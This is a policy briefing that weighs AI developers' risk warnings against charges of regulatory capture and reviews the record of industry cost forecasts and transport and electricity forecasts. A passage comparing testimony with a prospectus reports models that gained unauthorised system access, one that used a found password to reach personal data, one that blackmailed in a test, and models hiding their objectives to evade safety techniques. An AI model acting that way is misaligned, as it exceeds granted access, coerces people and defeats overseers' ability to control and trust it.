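Critics say that developers profit from warning about their own technology. One charge is that the warnings serve as advertising, because they imply that the technology is powerful enough to end civilisation. The other is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it, often so that smaller competitors cannot afford to comply.

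In October 2023, Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused large companies of spreading fear to win rules that would cripple open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify. In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, similarly accused Anthropic of pursuing a regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering.

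Sacks has since repeated it in several forms. In July 2026 he objected to labelling Chinese open models products of intellectual property theft, which he said would hurt American developers who build on them. He added that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition" (*David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition*, 2026). In September, after Amodei and Altman called for a slowdown, he accused their companies of wanting antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel" and of seeking an approval process that would replace product liability. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) also reports his simplest argument, that the two companies could avoid superintelligence by agreeing not to create it. He told CBS News that fears about AI were "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

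Some supporters of regulation are also suspicious of the companies. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) called Trump a fool for denying that AI needs regulation and warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

The critics who say the risks are exaggerated have interests too. Meta was giving away its models when LeCun worked there, and Ng and Sacks invest in start-ups that benefit from cheap open models. An adviser should apply the same test to them and treat their claims as weaker evidence too, because they have an interest in light regulation.

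Amodei answered Sacks in October 2025 by pointing out that Anthropic had supported SB 53, a California law that requires developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety plans, and that the bill exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million. He also argued that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. The exemption is good evidence against the claim that this particular law was designed to crush small rivals, but it is little help in judging other proposals, such as limits on open models.

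When Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives, two current employees publicly backed part of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that its staff "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the chance above 10 percent within the next decade. Fortune (2026) reported that he also said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. He said the risk from current models was low, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. His colleague Samuel Marks named commercial pressure as one reason companies keep developing AI.

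These statements are hard to explain as advertising. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and few companies would choose that moment to have a senior researcher announce that the company had no plan for its product's worst danger. The statements are strong evidence that the fear is sincere but weaker evidence that it is correct, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to take jobs in alignment research.

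Warnings have also hurt Anthropic politically. In the prospectus it published on 26 October 2026, the company told investors that its positions on AI regulation and safety could bring "political backlash". *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists possible consequences, including investigations and worse treatment in government contracts or staff visas. The company's most expensive fight, however, was over how the military could use its models. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. By June the department had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other suppliers, according to Fortune (2026). The episode shows that Anthropic will lose business over a principle, but the Pentagon was not punishing it for a forecast.

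### What the companies have asked for

If developers use warnings to capture regulators, they would probably lobby for rules that only they can meet. Their lobbying in 2025 and 2026 only partly fits this pattern.

OpenAI has moved away from supporting licensing. In 2023 Altman proposed a federal agency to license and audit AI models, and mentioned safety dozens of times. Goldman found references to safety notably absent from his testimony in 2025. In June 2026 he urged Congress to reject mandatory government approval before release and to spend more on testing by the Commerce Department (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*). A company trying to shut out rivals through licensing would be unlikely to campaign against it. But the shift suggests that OpenAI's emphasis on danger in its testimony depends on what it wants from the hearing.

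Anthropic has asked for stronger rules, though not always. In 2024 it opposed the original version of California's SB 1047. After amendments, Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but the governor vetoed it. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) contrasts that opposition with the company's support for the much weaker SB 53. In June 2026 Anthropic asked Congress to require independent safety tests for the most powerful models and not to override state laws without a rigorous federal law. It also proposed letting the government block dangerous deployments. Large companies could afford the tests more easily than small ones, but the power to block would apply to Anthropic as well.

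In September, OpenAI supported talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared that the result would let the industry police itself (Gold and Wu, 2026, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*).

Companies' public positions may also differ from their private ones. David Evan Harris, a former member of Meta's responsible AI team, told senators in 2024 that chief executives call for regulation while lobbyists arrive "with the goal of killing or hobbling" it (*Former OpenAI, Meta, Google officials urge Congress to adopt AI safety*). A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum accuses Anthropic of doing the same by opposing independent agencies and enforcement before harm occurs (*What could be more topical on the EAF*). Committee staff can test such accusations by comparing a company's testimony with the amendments its lobbyists send them.

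General statements that AI may be catastrophic belong near the 1.5 in the worked example, because a developer has several reasons to make them whether or not they are true. A detailed admission about the company's own model or its lack of a plan belongs closer to 5.

### What insiders know

Too much suspicion also does harm, because developers often know more than anyone else. Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University who had sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023, made this case to a Senate subcommittee. In *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024), she said that policymakers often treated AGI as "a science-fiction pipe dream or a marketing ploy", but that inside the companies it was an entirely serious goal. She said many of the people working toward it thought they could reach it within 10 or 20 years, and some within one to three.

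She explained that the companies' own researchers had seen a decade of steady improvement and regarded ChatGPT as one step in it, while outsiders saw a single leap. A committee that dismissed the insiders' expectations as sales talk in 2024 would have been badly prepared for the AI of 2026, even though the shortest of their timelines has already proved wrong.

Toner no longer had a seat on OpenAI's board to protect, though the board's public break with Altman in 2023 may have given her a grievance. Her testimony was still balanced on the main point. She said she did not know how long there was to prepare, and that experts "disagree wildly" about what to expect. She also described the pressure on companies to raise money, beat their competitors to market and hire scarce talent. Under that pressure, company insiders can be sincere in their forecasts and still prepare too hastily for what they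 predict.

Members of a group can all be sincere and still share the same error. People who think AGI is near are more likely to join a company that is trying to build it, and their shares are worth more if they are right. Private conversations inside a company are good evidence of what its staff believe, so they can help catch a witness who tells the committee something else.

Toner's remedies would back developers' claims with evidence that can be checked. She wanted companies to disclose their safety tests, their internal use of models and real incidents. She also wanted independent auditors to see confidential material under licence. Without audits, she said, lawmakers are "forced to rely on companies' own representations". She also asked for legal protection for employees who report dangers.

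### Comparing testimony with what investors hear

An adviser can look for differences in what a company tells each audience. ExxonMobil's scientists, for instance, predicted global warming while the company cast doubt on it in public. The most useful comparison is with a company's securities filings, because investors can sue over misleading ones.

The risk section of Anthropic's S-1, the prospectus an American company must file before it first sells shares to the public, contains 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. Mills calls its warnings among the most extreme in the history of such filings. But length is a poor guide to what a company believes, because lawyers add every risk they can think of. A company is more likely to be sued for omitting a danger than for mentioning one that never occurs. Specific facts, plans and commitments are better guides.

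| Subject | What Anthropic told lawmakers | What it told investors in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous behaviour | June 2025: a model resorted to blackmail in an extreme test, and Anthropic had not seen this in the real world | Four models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests |
| Control | September 2025: some risks are so hard to test for that they call for trust in developers | Its ability to measure how well its models are aligned "may decline" |
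| Timing | June 2025: powerful AI "could be buildable" by early 2027 | It must develop the best frontier models to succeed, and has committed about $750 billion to computing |

Clark's and Mills's accounts of dangerous behaviour do not conflict, because Clark testified more than a year earlier, but together they show that his reassurance is out of date. In one incident Mills describes, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access and reached an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no sign that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

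Anthropic's prospectus should worry a committee about control more than the testimony did. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company told investors its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives. It also told them that capabilities could advance faster than its safety measures. A legislator whom Clark had asked to trust developers would want to know both.

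Anthropic's computing commitments partly support its forecast of powerful AI by early 2027. They show that the company expects enormous demand, and it would lose heavily if that demand did not appear. But ordinary sales growth could justify much of the spending even if powerful AI did not arrive by then. The business plan is more closely tied to the forecast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the plan as depending on AI that improves its own successors, and on the claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without such AI.

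Legislators and investors heard different things about the size of the danger. Amodei has put the chance of catastrophe between 10 and 25 percent. Anthropic's prospectus warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" but gave no probability. Mowshowitz judged that the company had played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that the filing had little about risks to the public and argued for a second prospectus to cover them. Investors dislike the prospect of catastrophe, while legislators may respond to it with rules that the company wants, so an adviser should ask Anthropic for one estimate that it would give to both.

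Safety policies provide a further check. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus in October that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did. A witness who calls for a slowdown should be able to tell the committee what the company would do if its rivals refused. The adviser should also compare a company's current safety policy with earlier versions, since the critic on the Effective Altruism Forum accuses Anthropic of dropping commitments from its Responsible Scaling Policy without openly acknowledging it.

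Privately held companies publish no prospectus, but they do give forecasts to investors and lenders. A member can ask for these in a question for the record: "What date, probability and cost did you give your investors for this forecast, and why do they differ from what you told us?"

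## Checking the record: what industry said regulation would cost

Companies predicted ruinous costs from regulation long before AI companies existed, and researchers have checked some of those predictions against what firms later spent. Most retrospective studies of regulatory costs, however, test estimates by the agency that wrote the rule, and few test estimates by the companies that had to obey it. People who argue that regulation costs less than expected often don't distinguish between the two kinds of estimate.

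### How well regulators estimated the cost

In *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates*, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000) compared cost estimates with outcomes for 28 rules, most of them from two US agencies, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace hazards. As they explained in an earlier version covering 25 rules (1999), they looked for rules that had both a cost estimate from the agency and a fairly detailed later study, usually by independent analysts. They called an estimate accurate if the actual cost came within 25 percent of it. They left out industry's own estimates because companies may exaggerate for strategic reasons.

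The agencies overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated it for three. But EPA and OSHA underestimated unit cost, meaning the cost per plant or per ton of pollution removed, about as often as they overestimated it. In the earlier version, for example, EPA's estimate of unit cost was too high for three rules, too low for four and about right for four.

The two results differ because total cost also depends on how many plants pay and how much they clean up. Suppose an agency expects 100 plants to spend $200,000 each. The figures are invented, but Harrington and colleagues used a similar example.

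| What happens | Plants that pay | Cost per plant | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency's forecast | 100 | $200,000 | $20 million |
| Engineers find a cheaper method | 100 | $100,000 | $10 million |
| Half the plants ignore the rule | 50 | $200,000 | $10 million |
| The method costs more, and most plants ignore the rule | 30 | $300,000 | $9 million |
| There are twice as many plants, and each pays half as much | 200 | $100,000 | $20 million |

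The forecast of total cost is far too high in three of these outcomes, but the rule is a bargain only if engineers find a cheaper method. When plants ignore the rule, spending is lower, but so are the benefits to the public. After OSHA limited emissions in 1976 from coke ovens, which make fuel for steelmaking, steel companies spent far less than the agency had forecast, mainly because many did not fully comply. Each unit of improvement cost more than OSHA had expected.

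Rules that use prices or tradable permits were an exception. The earlier version included eight such rules. Regulators overestimated the unit cost of seven, and the evidence on the eighth was unclear.

*A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) set a higher bar for evidence, using only peer-reviewed studies published since 2000. That left 28 studies of 13 EPA rules. For 10 of the 13, companies didn't comply in the way EPA had expected. Car factories, for instance, changed their paints instead of installing expensive equipment to clean their exhaust air. EPA probably overestimated unit costs for four rules, at least for some of the companies affected, and underestimated them for at least two. The reviewers could judge total cost for only three rules. EPA's estimate was probably too high for two and about right for the other. They drew no general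 conclusion about whether estimates tend to be too high or too low. Two of the reviewers worked at EPA, but they probably weren't trying to flatter the agency, since they reported that it misjudged how companies would respond to most of the rules studied.

Two other reviews found a weaker tendency to overestimate costs than Harrington and colleagues did. In a 2005 report by the White House budget office, agencies overestimated the cost of 16 rules, underestimated 12 and were about right on 12. The 34 comparisons in *Retrospective Analysis of US Federal Environmental Regulation* suggest a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, concludes that agencies inflate benefits and understate costs. Its evidence is almost all about benefits, which agencies overestimated by at least 25 percent in 10 of 22 cases. Legislators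 who lower a cost estimate therefore have reason to question the benefit estimate too.

Even the actual cost can be hard to establish. EPA forecast that its limits on mercury and other toxic emissions from power plants would cost $9.6 billion. According to Mondaq's *Will We Ever Stop Overestimating the Cost of Complying with Environmental Regulations*, a lawyer's commentary, the true cost was much lower, but people kept citing the forecast in politics and in court. Center for Progressive Reform's *(Mis)Estimating Regulatory Costs* explains that many coal plants closed after the rule took effect, and nobody can say exactly how many closed because of it rather than because natural gas had become cheap.

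### What companies predicted

The evidence on industry's own estimates is much thinner. *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (Simpson, 2011) summarises most of it. A 1980 study of five rules found that industry overestimated the necessary capital spending for four of them and EPA for three. A 2002 study of US fuel and vehicle rules found that EPA's forecasts of price increases were closer to the truth than industry's. A 2002 European study found that the figures companies gave during negotiations were consistently too high.

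The most quoted cases come from the economists Eban Goodstein and Hart Hodges, who listed a dozen in The American Prospect in 1997. The original estimate was too high in all of them and at least double the actual cost in all but one. Most of the figures in the article come from regulators or their consultants, although Simpson describes Hodges' work as a test of industry's estimates. Only the cases of sulphur dioxide, benzene and car air conditioners include a figure attributed to industry. For vinyl chloride, industry predicted disaster without giving a figure.

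| Case | Industry's forecast | Regulator's forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sulphur dioxide, per ton | $1,500 | $750 | Permits at about $100 in 1997 |
| Benzene, per plant | $350,000 | Not given | Almost nothing |
| Ozone-depleting gas in car air conditioners, per car | $650 to $1,200 | Not given | $40 to $400 |
| Vinyl chloride, per year | "Economic disaster" | $109 million, for a looser limit | About $20 million |

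The sulphur dioxide figures need the most care. Since 1995 US power companies have needed a permit for each ton they emit, and they can buy and sell the permits. Goodstein and Hodges thought industry had overestimated the cost by a factor of four to eight. A permit price of $100 suggests a factor of 15, but the price was lower because the government had issued more permits at the start than people expected. Some of the saving also had nothing to do with the rule, because railway deregulation made low-sulphur coal cheaper to transport. That and other outside changes would have cut emissions by about two million tons anyway.

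A permit price is also a poor guide to total spending, because it reflects the cost of removing one more ton. Fraas and colleagues report that power companies spent roughly $700 million to $900 million a year in 1995 and 1996, within EPA's forecast of $700 million to $1.5 billion. Some had built expensive equipment to clean exhaust gases, and many cut emissions more than they had to and saved the spare permits. A lobbyist and an environmentalist could both quote accurate figures for this rule, one using the permit price and the other total spending, and reach opposite conclusions about EPA's forecast.

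Industry was more clearly wrong about benzene, a chemical that causes cancer. Shortly after companies made their forecast in the late 1970s, they found substitutes for it, and the cost of controlling it almost disappeared. Car makers' forecasts for air conditioners were also too high, but by an uncertain amount. The lowest forecast was about 1.6 times the highest later estimate, and the highest forecast was 30 times the lowest later estimate.

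Vinyl chloride, the raw material of PVC plastic, causes cancer, and in 1974 OSHA proposed to limit workers' exposure to it. The president of Firestone's plastics division said that a limit of one part per million would put the industry "on a collision course with economic disaster". OSHA's consultant thought the industry could not meet that limit, and estimated the cost of a looser one. OSHA adopted one part per million anyway. Companies met it for about $20 million a year, and PVC prices rose about 6 percent.

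At least one of the dire predictions about vinyl chloride was never tested. *OSHA Vinyl Chloride Standard Quotes*, a collection by the pro-regulation Cry Wolf Project, includes a statement by Hooker Chemical that it could not keep its plants running under a limit of "no detectable level", but OSHA adopted a looser limit. Before calling a company's forecast wrong, an adviser has to check that it was about the rule that passed.

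Goodstein and Hodges also describe a 1990 forecast of job losses. In a report for the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, the economist Robert Hahn and a co-author predicted that proposed amendments to the Clean Air Act would directly eliminate at least 20,000 jobs, mostly at coke ovens. Over almost seven years, fewer than 7,000 workers received the retraining aid set up for people whose jobs the law affected. Most were coal miners, and none came from a closed coke plant. More people than that probably lost their jobs, since some never claim aid, but coke production had grown in the meantime.

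The list is not a fair sample of industry's forecasts. Goodstein and Hodges included every case they could find in which researchers had compared an estimate with the actual cost, and researchers may be more likely to revisit an estimate that looks badly wrong. Harrington and colleagues also objected that some of the "actual" costs were only later forecasts, and that the two economists had ignored what would have happened without the rule. The list treats the coke oven limit as a simple overestimate, although much of the difference between the estimated and actual costs came from companies that did not comply. The list also leaves out forecasts that persuaded a government to drop a rule, because there is no actual cost to compare them with.

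### Why most estimates can be too high without bias

Simpson, who worked at EPA, raised a statistical objection to reading bias into these results. Suppose a regulator forecasts that each of ten rules will cost $100 million. Eight end up costing $50 million each, and the other two cost $300 million each. The total is $1 billion, as forecast, even though the regulator overestimated the cost of eight of the ten rules.

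The forecasts and the actual costs both total $1 billion, so the regulator was right on average. Yet it overestimated the cost of eight of the ten rules. The ratio of estimated to actual cost is 2 for each of those eight and one third for each of the other two, so the average ratio is 1.67. Someone who saw only the ratios would conclude that the regulator exaggerates costs by two thirds.

Costs are skewed because they cannot fall far below zero but can rise a very long way, so a few very high costs pull the average above the typical case. Ratios of forecast to actual cost make the problem worse, since they become enormous when the actual cost is close to nothing. The benzene case alone could dominate any average of these ratios. Comparing total forecast costs with total actual costs avoids this, although the most expensive rules then have the most influence on the result.

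Simpson tested for bias by fitting a line through the estimated and actual costs of 18 rules from the United States, Canada, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. If estimates were unbiased, each extra dollar of estimated cost should go with an extra dollar of actual cost. He got 95 cents, too close to a dollar to show bias, but the margin of error runs from about 77 cents to $1.13, so the estimates may still have been moderately too high or too low. Individual estimates were often badly wrong, ranging from about a fifth of the actual cost to 11 times as much. Only one of the 18 rules came from EPA. In the journal version, *Do regulators overestimate the costs of regulation?* (2015), Simpson warned that failing to find bias in such limited data is not strong evidence that there is none.

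He did not test industry's estimates, but by the same reasoning the famous cases prove little. If industry's forecasts were right on average, some rules should cost far more than industry predicted. If one rule in five did, a random list of 12 rules would include none of them only about 7 percent of the time, but a random list of three would include none about half the time. Goodstein and Hodges have three cases with figures from industry. The better reason to expect companies to exaggerate is that they gain from it, and the three cases are consistent with that.

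### Why estimates run high

Companies find cheaper methods once they have to. In 1986 nobody had a commercial way to make HFC-134a, a gas that does not damage the ozone layer, but since 1991 most new American car air conditioners have used it. Companies brought a better way of removing vinyl chloride from plastic to market within a year of OSHA's rule. This takes time, so a cost estimate can be right if a rule takes effect at once and wrong if it takes effect three years later. Expected inventions can also fail to appear. When EPA set targets for renewable fuel, it counted on large supplies of ethanol from grasses and farm waste. Producers never made that much, so EPA probably underestimated the cost.

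Regulators often estimate the worst case on purpose. *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health*, a 1995 report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, compared OSHA's estimates for eight standards with what happened afterwards. It found that OSHA had usually assumed companies would use conventional equipment, partly because it had to prove to the courts that they could comply. The actual cost was often considerably lower. Companies can also overestimate without intending to mislead. A company engineer asked to estimate the cost of a rule that may never pass has little reason to design a clever solution, and will probably quote the price of equipment already on sale.

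Bargaining pushes the figures up further. Agencies get much of their cost data from the companies they are about to regulate. Those companies complain when an estimate is too low, but nobody has the same reason to complain when it is too high. In the 1970s almost all the detailed comments on EPA's water pollution rules came from the affected industries, and between drafts EPA loosened the rules and raised its cost estimates. *Not Too Costly, After All* (2004), a report by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, describes how an industry council estimated the cost of a proposed OSHA policy on carcinogens in 1977. The council studied seven chemicals out of thousands, chosen to show the greatest burden, and admitted under cross-examination that other choices could give other results. Agencies also often soften a rule shortly before adopting it but don't update the estimate, so the forecast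 may describe a stricter rule than the one companies have to follow.

Cost estimates can also look too high when companies don't fully comply. OSHA expected companies to redesign their plants to meet its 1978 limit on lead exposure, but they mostly gave workers protective equipment instead. They spent less than OSHA had forecast, and the air in those plants was still heavily contaminated years later.

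### What carries over to AI rules

This record gives the most reason to doubt claims that an industry cannot survive a rule. The Office of Technology Assessment found that companies could usually comply when OSHA had judged a standard feasible, and the vinyl chloride industry met a limit that OSHA's own consultant had called unattainable. A committee should start out sceptical when told that an AI bill would make development impossible. But OSHA studied each industry before adopting a standard, and a bill that no agency has examined may contain a requirement that developers cannot meet.

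There is much less evidence on the costs AI developers talk about most. Retrospective studies count equipment, staff and running costs. Harrington and colleagues excluded discouraged investment, lost innovation and managers' attention because nobody can measure them for a single rule. In economic models, the long-run cost to society of environmental regulation as a whole is 30 to 50 percent higher than direct spending, but nobody has tested those models against real outcomes. When Altman warned senators in 2025 that American AI must not be "slowed down", he was talking about this kind of cost, so an adviser can't dismiss his warning on the grounds that companies overestimated the price of cleaning up benzene.

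Whether engineers can make a rule cheaper to follow depends on how the legislature writes it. If a bill requires developers to show that a model will not help someone make a pathogen, they can look for a cheaper way to show it. They have less room to cut costs under Senator Warner's proposal to give a safety board new models at least 45 days before release, because engineering can't shorten the 45 days. The rule would delay release less if the board could test a model while the company is still doing its own tests, so legislators should ask how much the two periods would overlap.

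The committee should also ask for unit cost and quantity separately. Suppose a company says that a testing rule would cost it $60 million a year, because it releases 12 models and each test costs $5 million. If the bill covers only the three most powerful models, the cost is $15 million. Staff can check how many models a bill covers by reading it, even if they cannot check the price of a test. They should also note which draft the company used for its estimate, since amendments often change the number of models covered first.

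Cost forecasts may instead be too low when the public pays. Goodstein and Hodges found that governments had underestimated the cost of cleaning up existing pollution. In 1972 the EPA estimated that sewage treatment would need $12.6 billion, but spending by 1981 exceeded $160 billion. If an AI bill sets up a government laboratory to test models, its sponsors' low estimate deserves as much suspicion as the companies' high one.

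## Checking the record: forecasts of traffic and electricity demand

Forecasts of traffic and electricity demand have a clearer record than forecasts of regulatory cost, because someone usually counts the passengers on a new railway, while researchers rarely find out what a regulation cost. Demand forecasts also resemble what AI developers tell legislators about power demand, because in both cases a government has to commit money years ahead based on a forecast from someone who wants the project to go ahead.

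### Railways, roads and toll roads

*How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl 2013, first published in a planning journal in 2005) covers 210 transport projects in 14 countries. It compares the forecast that decision makers had when they approved each project with the traffic in the first year of operation. The sample is not random, since it includes only projects with good records of both numbers.

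Rail forecasts were far too high. Across 25 lines, passenger numbers averaged 51 percent below forecast, and more than nine lines in ten fell short. The researchers excluded two German lines as outliers, and including them reduces the average shortfall to about 40 percent. People who quote the study sometimes say instead that rail forecasts were 106 percent too high. That is also correct, because if a line attracts 49 passengers for every 100 forecast, the forecast was about twice the actual number.

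Traffic on the 183 road projects averaged 9.5 percent above forecast, but many forecasts were far too high or far too low. Half missed by more than 20 percent, and a quarter by more than 40. Errors in the road forecasts varied at least as widely as those in the rail forecasts, so rail use was probably no harder to predict. But nearly all the rail errors were in the same direction.

Errors in either direction cost money. The forecast for Bangkok's Skytrain was 2.5 times the actual number of passengers, so the city has idle carriages and platforms too long for its trains. In Britain, auditors found roads that were too small because forecasts were too low, and widening a busy road costs much more than building it wide in the first place.

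Toll roads fall between the two. Their forecasts usually come from companies that are bidding for the road or borrowing to build it. *Traffic forecasting risk study update 2004* (2004) describes Robert Bain's research for the credit-rating agency Standard & Poor's, which began with 32 toll roads and grew to 87. The forecasts were generally 20 to 30 percent too high. After correcting for that bias, Bain found little difference in accuracy between toll roads and the mostly toll-free roads in Flyvbjerg's sample. Frontier Economics (2014), a consultancy, reports that people mainly blame over-optimistic traffic forecasts for the financial failure of three Australian toll tunnels: the Cross City and Lane Cove tunnels in Sydney and CLEM7 in Brisbane. Operators often cut tolls in the early years to attract drivers, so comparing a forecast with traffic counts can make it look more accurate than it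 was.

A much larger study of roads, *The changing accuracy of traffic forecasts*, covered 1,291 projects in the United States and Europe. Traffic averaged 6 percent below forecast, and the typical miss in either direction was 17 percent. The apparent conflict with Flyvbjerg's result seems to come from the different periods the two studies cover. Roads that opened from the 1980s to the early 2000s carried more traffic than forecast, and later ones carried less. Much of the later shortfall came from the recession. With an adjustment for high unemployment between 2008 and 2014, traffic averaged 1 percent above forecast. Road forecasters had no obvious reason to guess too high or too low, but their forecasts missed in the same direction when the economy changed unexpectedly.

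McCahill (2019), in *How reliable are traffic forecasts?*, reports a more practical measure from the same research. About 95 percent of the forecasts were accurate to within half a lane. For most of these roads, a 17 percent error would not have changed the number of lanes needed. An adviser can likewise ask how wrong any forecast would have to be before the committee should vote differently.

### Optimism, deception or selection

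Flyvbjerg and colleagues concluded that the rail errors indicated intent, because they expected honest mistakes to make some forecasts too high and others too low, as happened with roads. They also collected explanations for the gap between forecast and actual traffic on 234 projects. For rail, "deliberately slanted forecasts" was one of the two most common explanations. For roads, the common ones were technical, such as old data and land being developed differently than planned.

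People can also be too optimistic without wanting to deceive anyone. Flyvbjerg and colleagues retell a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who joined a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. Team members wrote down privately, with no thought of impressing a funder, how long they expected the work to take. Their estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months. The work took eight years.

A third explanation, besides optimism and deceit, is selection. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, pointed out that governments choose projects partly because of their forecasts, and that this selection alone can make unbiased forecasts look inflated.

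Suppose ten towns each want a rail line, and each line would attract 10,000 passengers a day. The forecasters are honest but imprecise. They forecast 6,000 passengers for two of the towns, 8,000 for two, 10,000 for two, 12,000 for two and 14,000 for two, so the average forecast is exactly right. The government can afford two lines and picks the two with the highest forecasts. Both attract 10,000 passengers a day, 29 percent below the forecast of 14,000. Nobody learns that the 6,000 forecasts were too low, because those lines are never built.

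Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the bidder who most overestimates an item's value wins it and pays too much. It fits toll roads closely, because the company with the highest traffic forecast can afford to offer the most for the right to build.

The shortfall is smaller when the government selects a larger share of the projects. If the government in the example could afford four lines, the shortfall would be 23 percent instead of 29, and if it built all ten, there would be none. The shortfall is also smaller when some projects are much better than others, because the best ones are then chosen despite errors in the forecasts. Eliasson and Fosgerau proved that projects selected by forecast will still turn out better on average than projects picked at random, as long as better projects tend to get better forecasts.

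One simulation used 461 road and rail proposals for Sweden's transport plan to estimate how much choosing the projects that look best overstates their benefits. It treated the stated costs and benefits as true, added random errors and picked the 100 proposals that then looked best. The chosen projects' benefits were overstated by about 15 percent when the typical error was 30 percent, and by about 30 percent when it was 50 percent.

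The rail forecasts in Flyvbjerg's sample were 106 percent too high. Selection could produce an error that large only if the forecasts were much less precise, or the competition for funds much harsher, than in most of these simulations. Selection probably explains part of the rail shortfall, and optimism or deception could explain the rest. Selection could also explain most of the toll-road error.

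The contrast between rail and road does not show whether the errors came from deliberate deception. Rail promoters compete harder for public money, which gives them a stronger reason to exaggerate but also makes the winner's curse stronger. The stated explanations would be good evidence if project managers had confessed to slanting their own forecasts, since such an admission could harm them. But some of the explanations came from researchers, and the data do not show which. Eliasson and Fosgerau accept that there is substantial evidence of deliberate deception, but they object to inferring it from the size of the errors.

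Better evidence comes from American public transport, where forecasts improved after scrutiny increased. *Are public transit investments based on accurate forecasts?* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examined 164 large projects. Ridership averaged about 52 percent below forecast for forecasts made before 2000, and about 22 percent below for later ones. The improvement followed the introduction of new analytical and evaluation tools in the federal grant programme that pays for many such projects. The earlier average is not very reliable, because the overall shortfall of 24.6 percent implies that only about 14 of the 164 forecasts were made before 2000, but it matches Flyvbjerg's figure for rail almost exactly.

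Much of the remaining shortfall may be due to bad luck. Hoque (2022), in *Accuracy and Uncertainty in Traffic and Transit Ridership Forecasts*, found that bus ridership in American cities fell almost 15 percent between 2012 and 2018 and rail ridership about 4 percent, even though the economy and population were growing. The main causes included ride-hailing, cheaper petrol and higher fares, and few forecasters could have foreseen all of them. The federal tools may have worked by improving honest forecasts or by discouraging dishonest ones, but a committee can benefit from scrutinising forecasts without knowing which.

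Committees also select forecasts, often without noticing. When staff invite the witness with the most striking prediction, or quote the largest of six estimates in a briefing, they make the same kind of choice as picking the town with the forecast of 14,000.

### What utilities told state commissions

To rule out the winner's curse, a researcher needs forecasts that nobody selected. Some electricity demand forecasts meet this condition because many American utilities must include them in the long-range plans they file with state regulators, whether or not the forecasts help anyone win anything.

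*Load Forecasting in Electric Utility Integrated Resource Planning* (Carvallo, Larsen and colleagues, 2016), a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study, compared the demand forecasts in plans that 12 western utilities filed in the early and mid-2000s with actual demand up to 2014. Eleven of the 12 utilities overestimated the growth in energy use. Of the 11 that forecast peak demand, the highest load at any moment, eight overestimated its growth, two underestimated it and one was right.

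The errors varied widely. Over the whole period, one utility forecast 2 percent less energy than its customers used, while another, Portland General Electric, forecast 19 percent more. Portland General Electric expected demand to grow 2.6 percent a year, but demand grew 0.2 percent a year. Over ten years, those rates would mean growth of 29 percent and 2 percent. Demand generally grew slowest at the utilities that had forecast the fastest growth.

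The 2008 recession, whose depth no utility could reasonably have predicted, explains much of this. But later plans were still too high, because utilities lowered their forecasts each time demand fell short, then assumed that the economy would soon recover as it had after earlier recessions. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found the same habit, known as assumption drag, among Danish road planners. After the oil crises of the 1970s cut traffic, the planners assumed that the drop would last, and by the late 1980s their forecasts were too low by 55 percent.

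Utilities also had a reason to forecast high. State regulators generally let them earn a return on what they build, so a forecast of rapid growth justifies more building. Carvallo and colleagues found that the 12 utilities together added about as much capacity as they had planned, although demand barely grew. That fits this incentive, but some of the new plants replaced old ones, and the study cannot show why anyone chose a particular forecast. The safest conclusion is that these forecasts were statistically biased and that the motive is uncertain.

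No utility in the sample published enough detail for an outsider to reproduce its forecast, so a regulator who wanted to challenge a forecast could not check the model behind it. Three quarters of the utilities relied on economic forecasts from outside sources, most of which were proprietary.

Utilities with many industrial customers made larger errors, partly because factories are big and sensitive to the economy. The utilities also said that industrial companies commonly announce plans to arrive or expand but rarely warn that they are about to close. A utility that adds up these announcements will count nearly all of the growth and miss most of the decline.

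### Data centres that may never open

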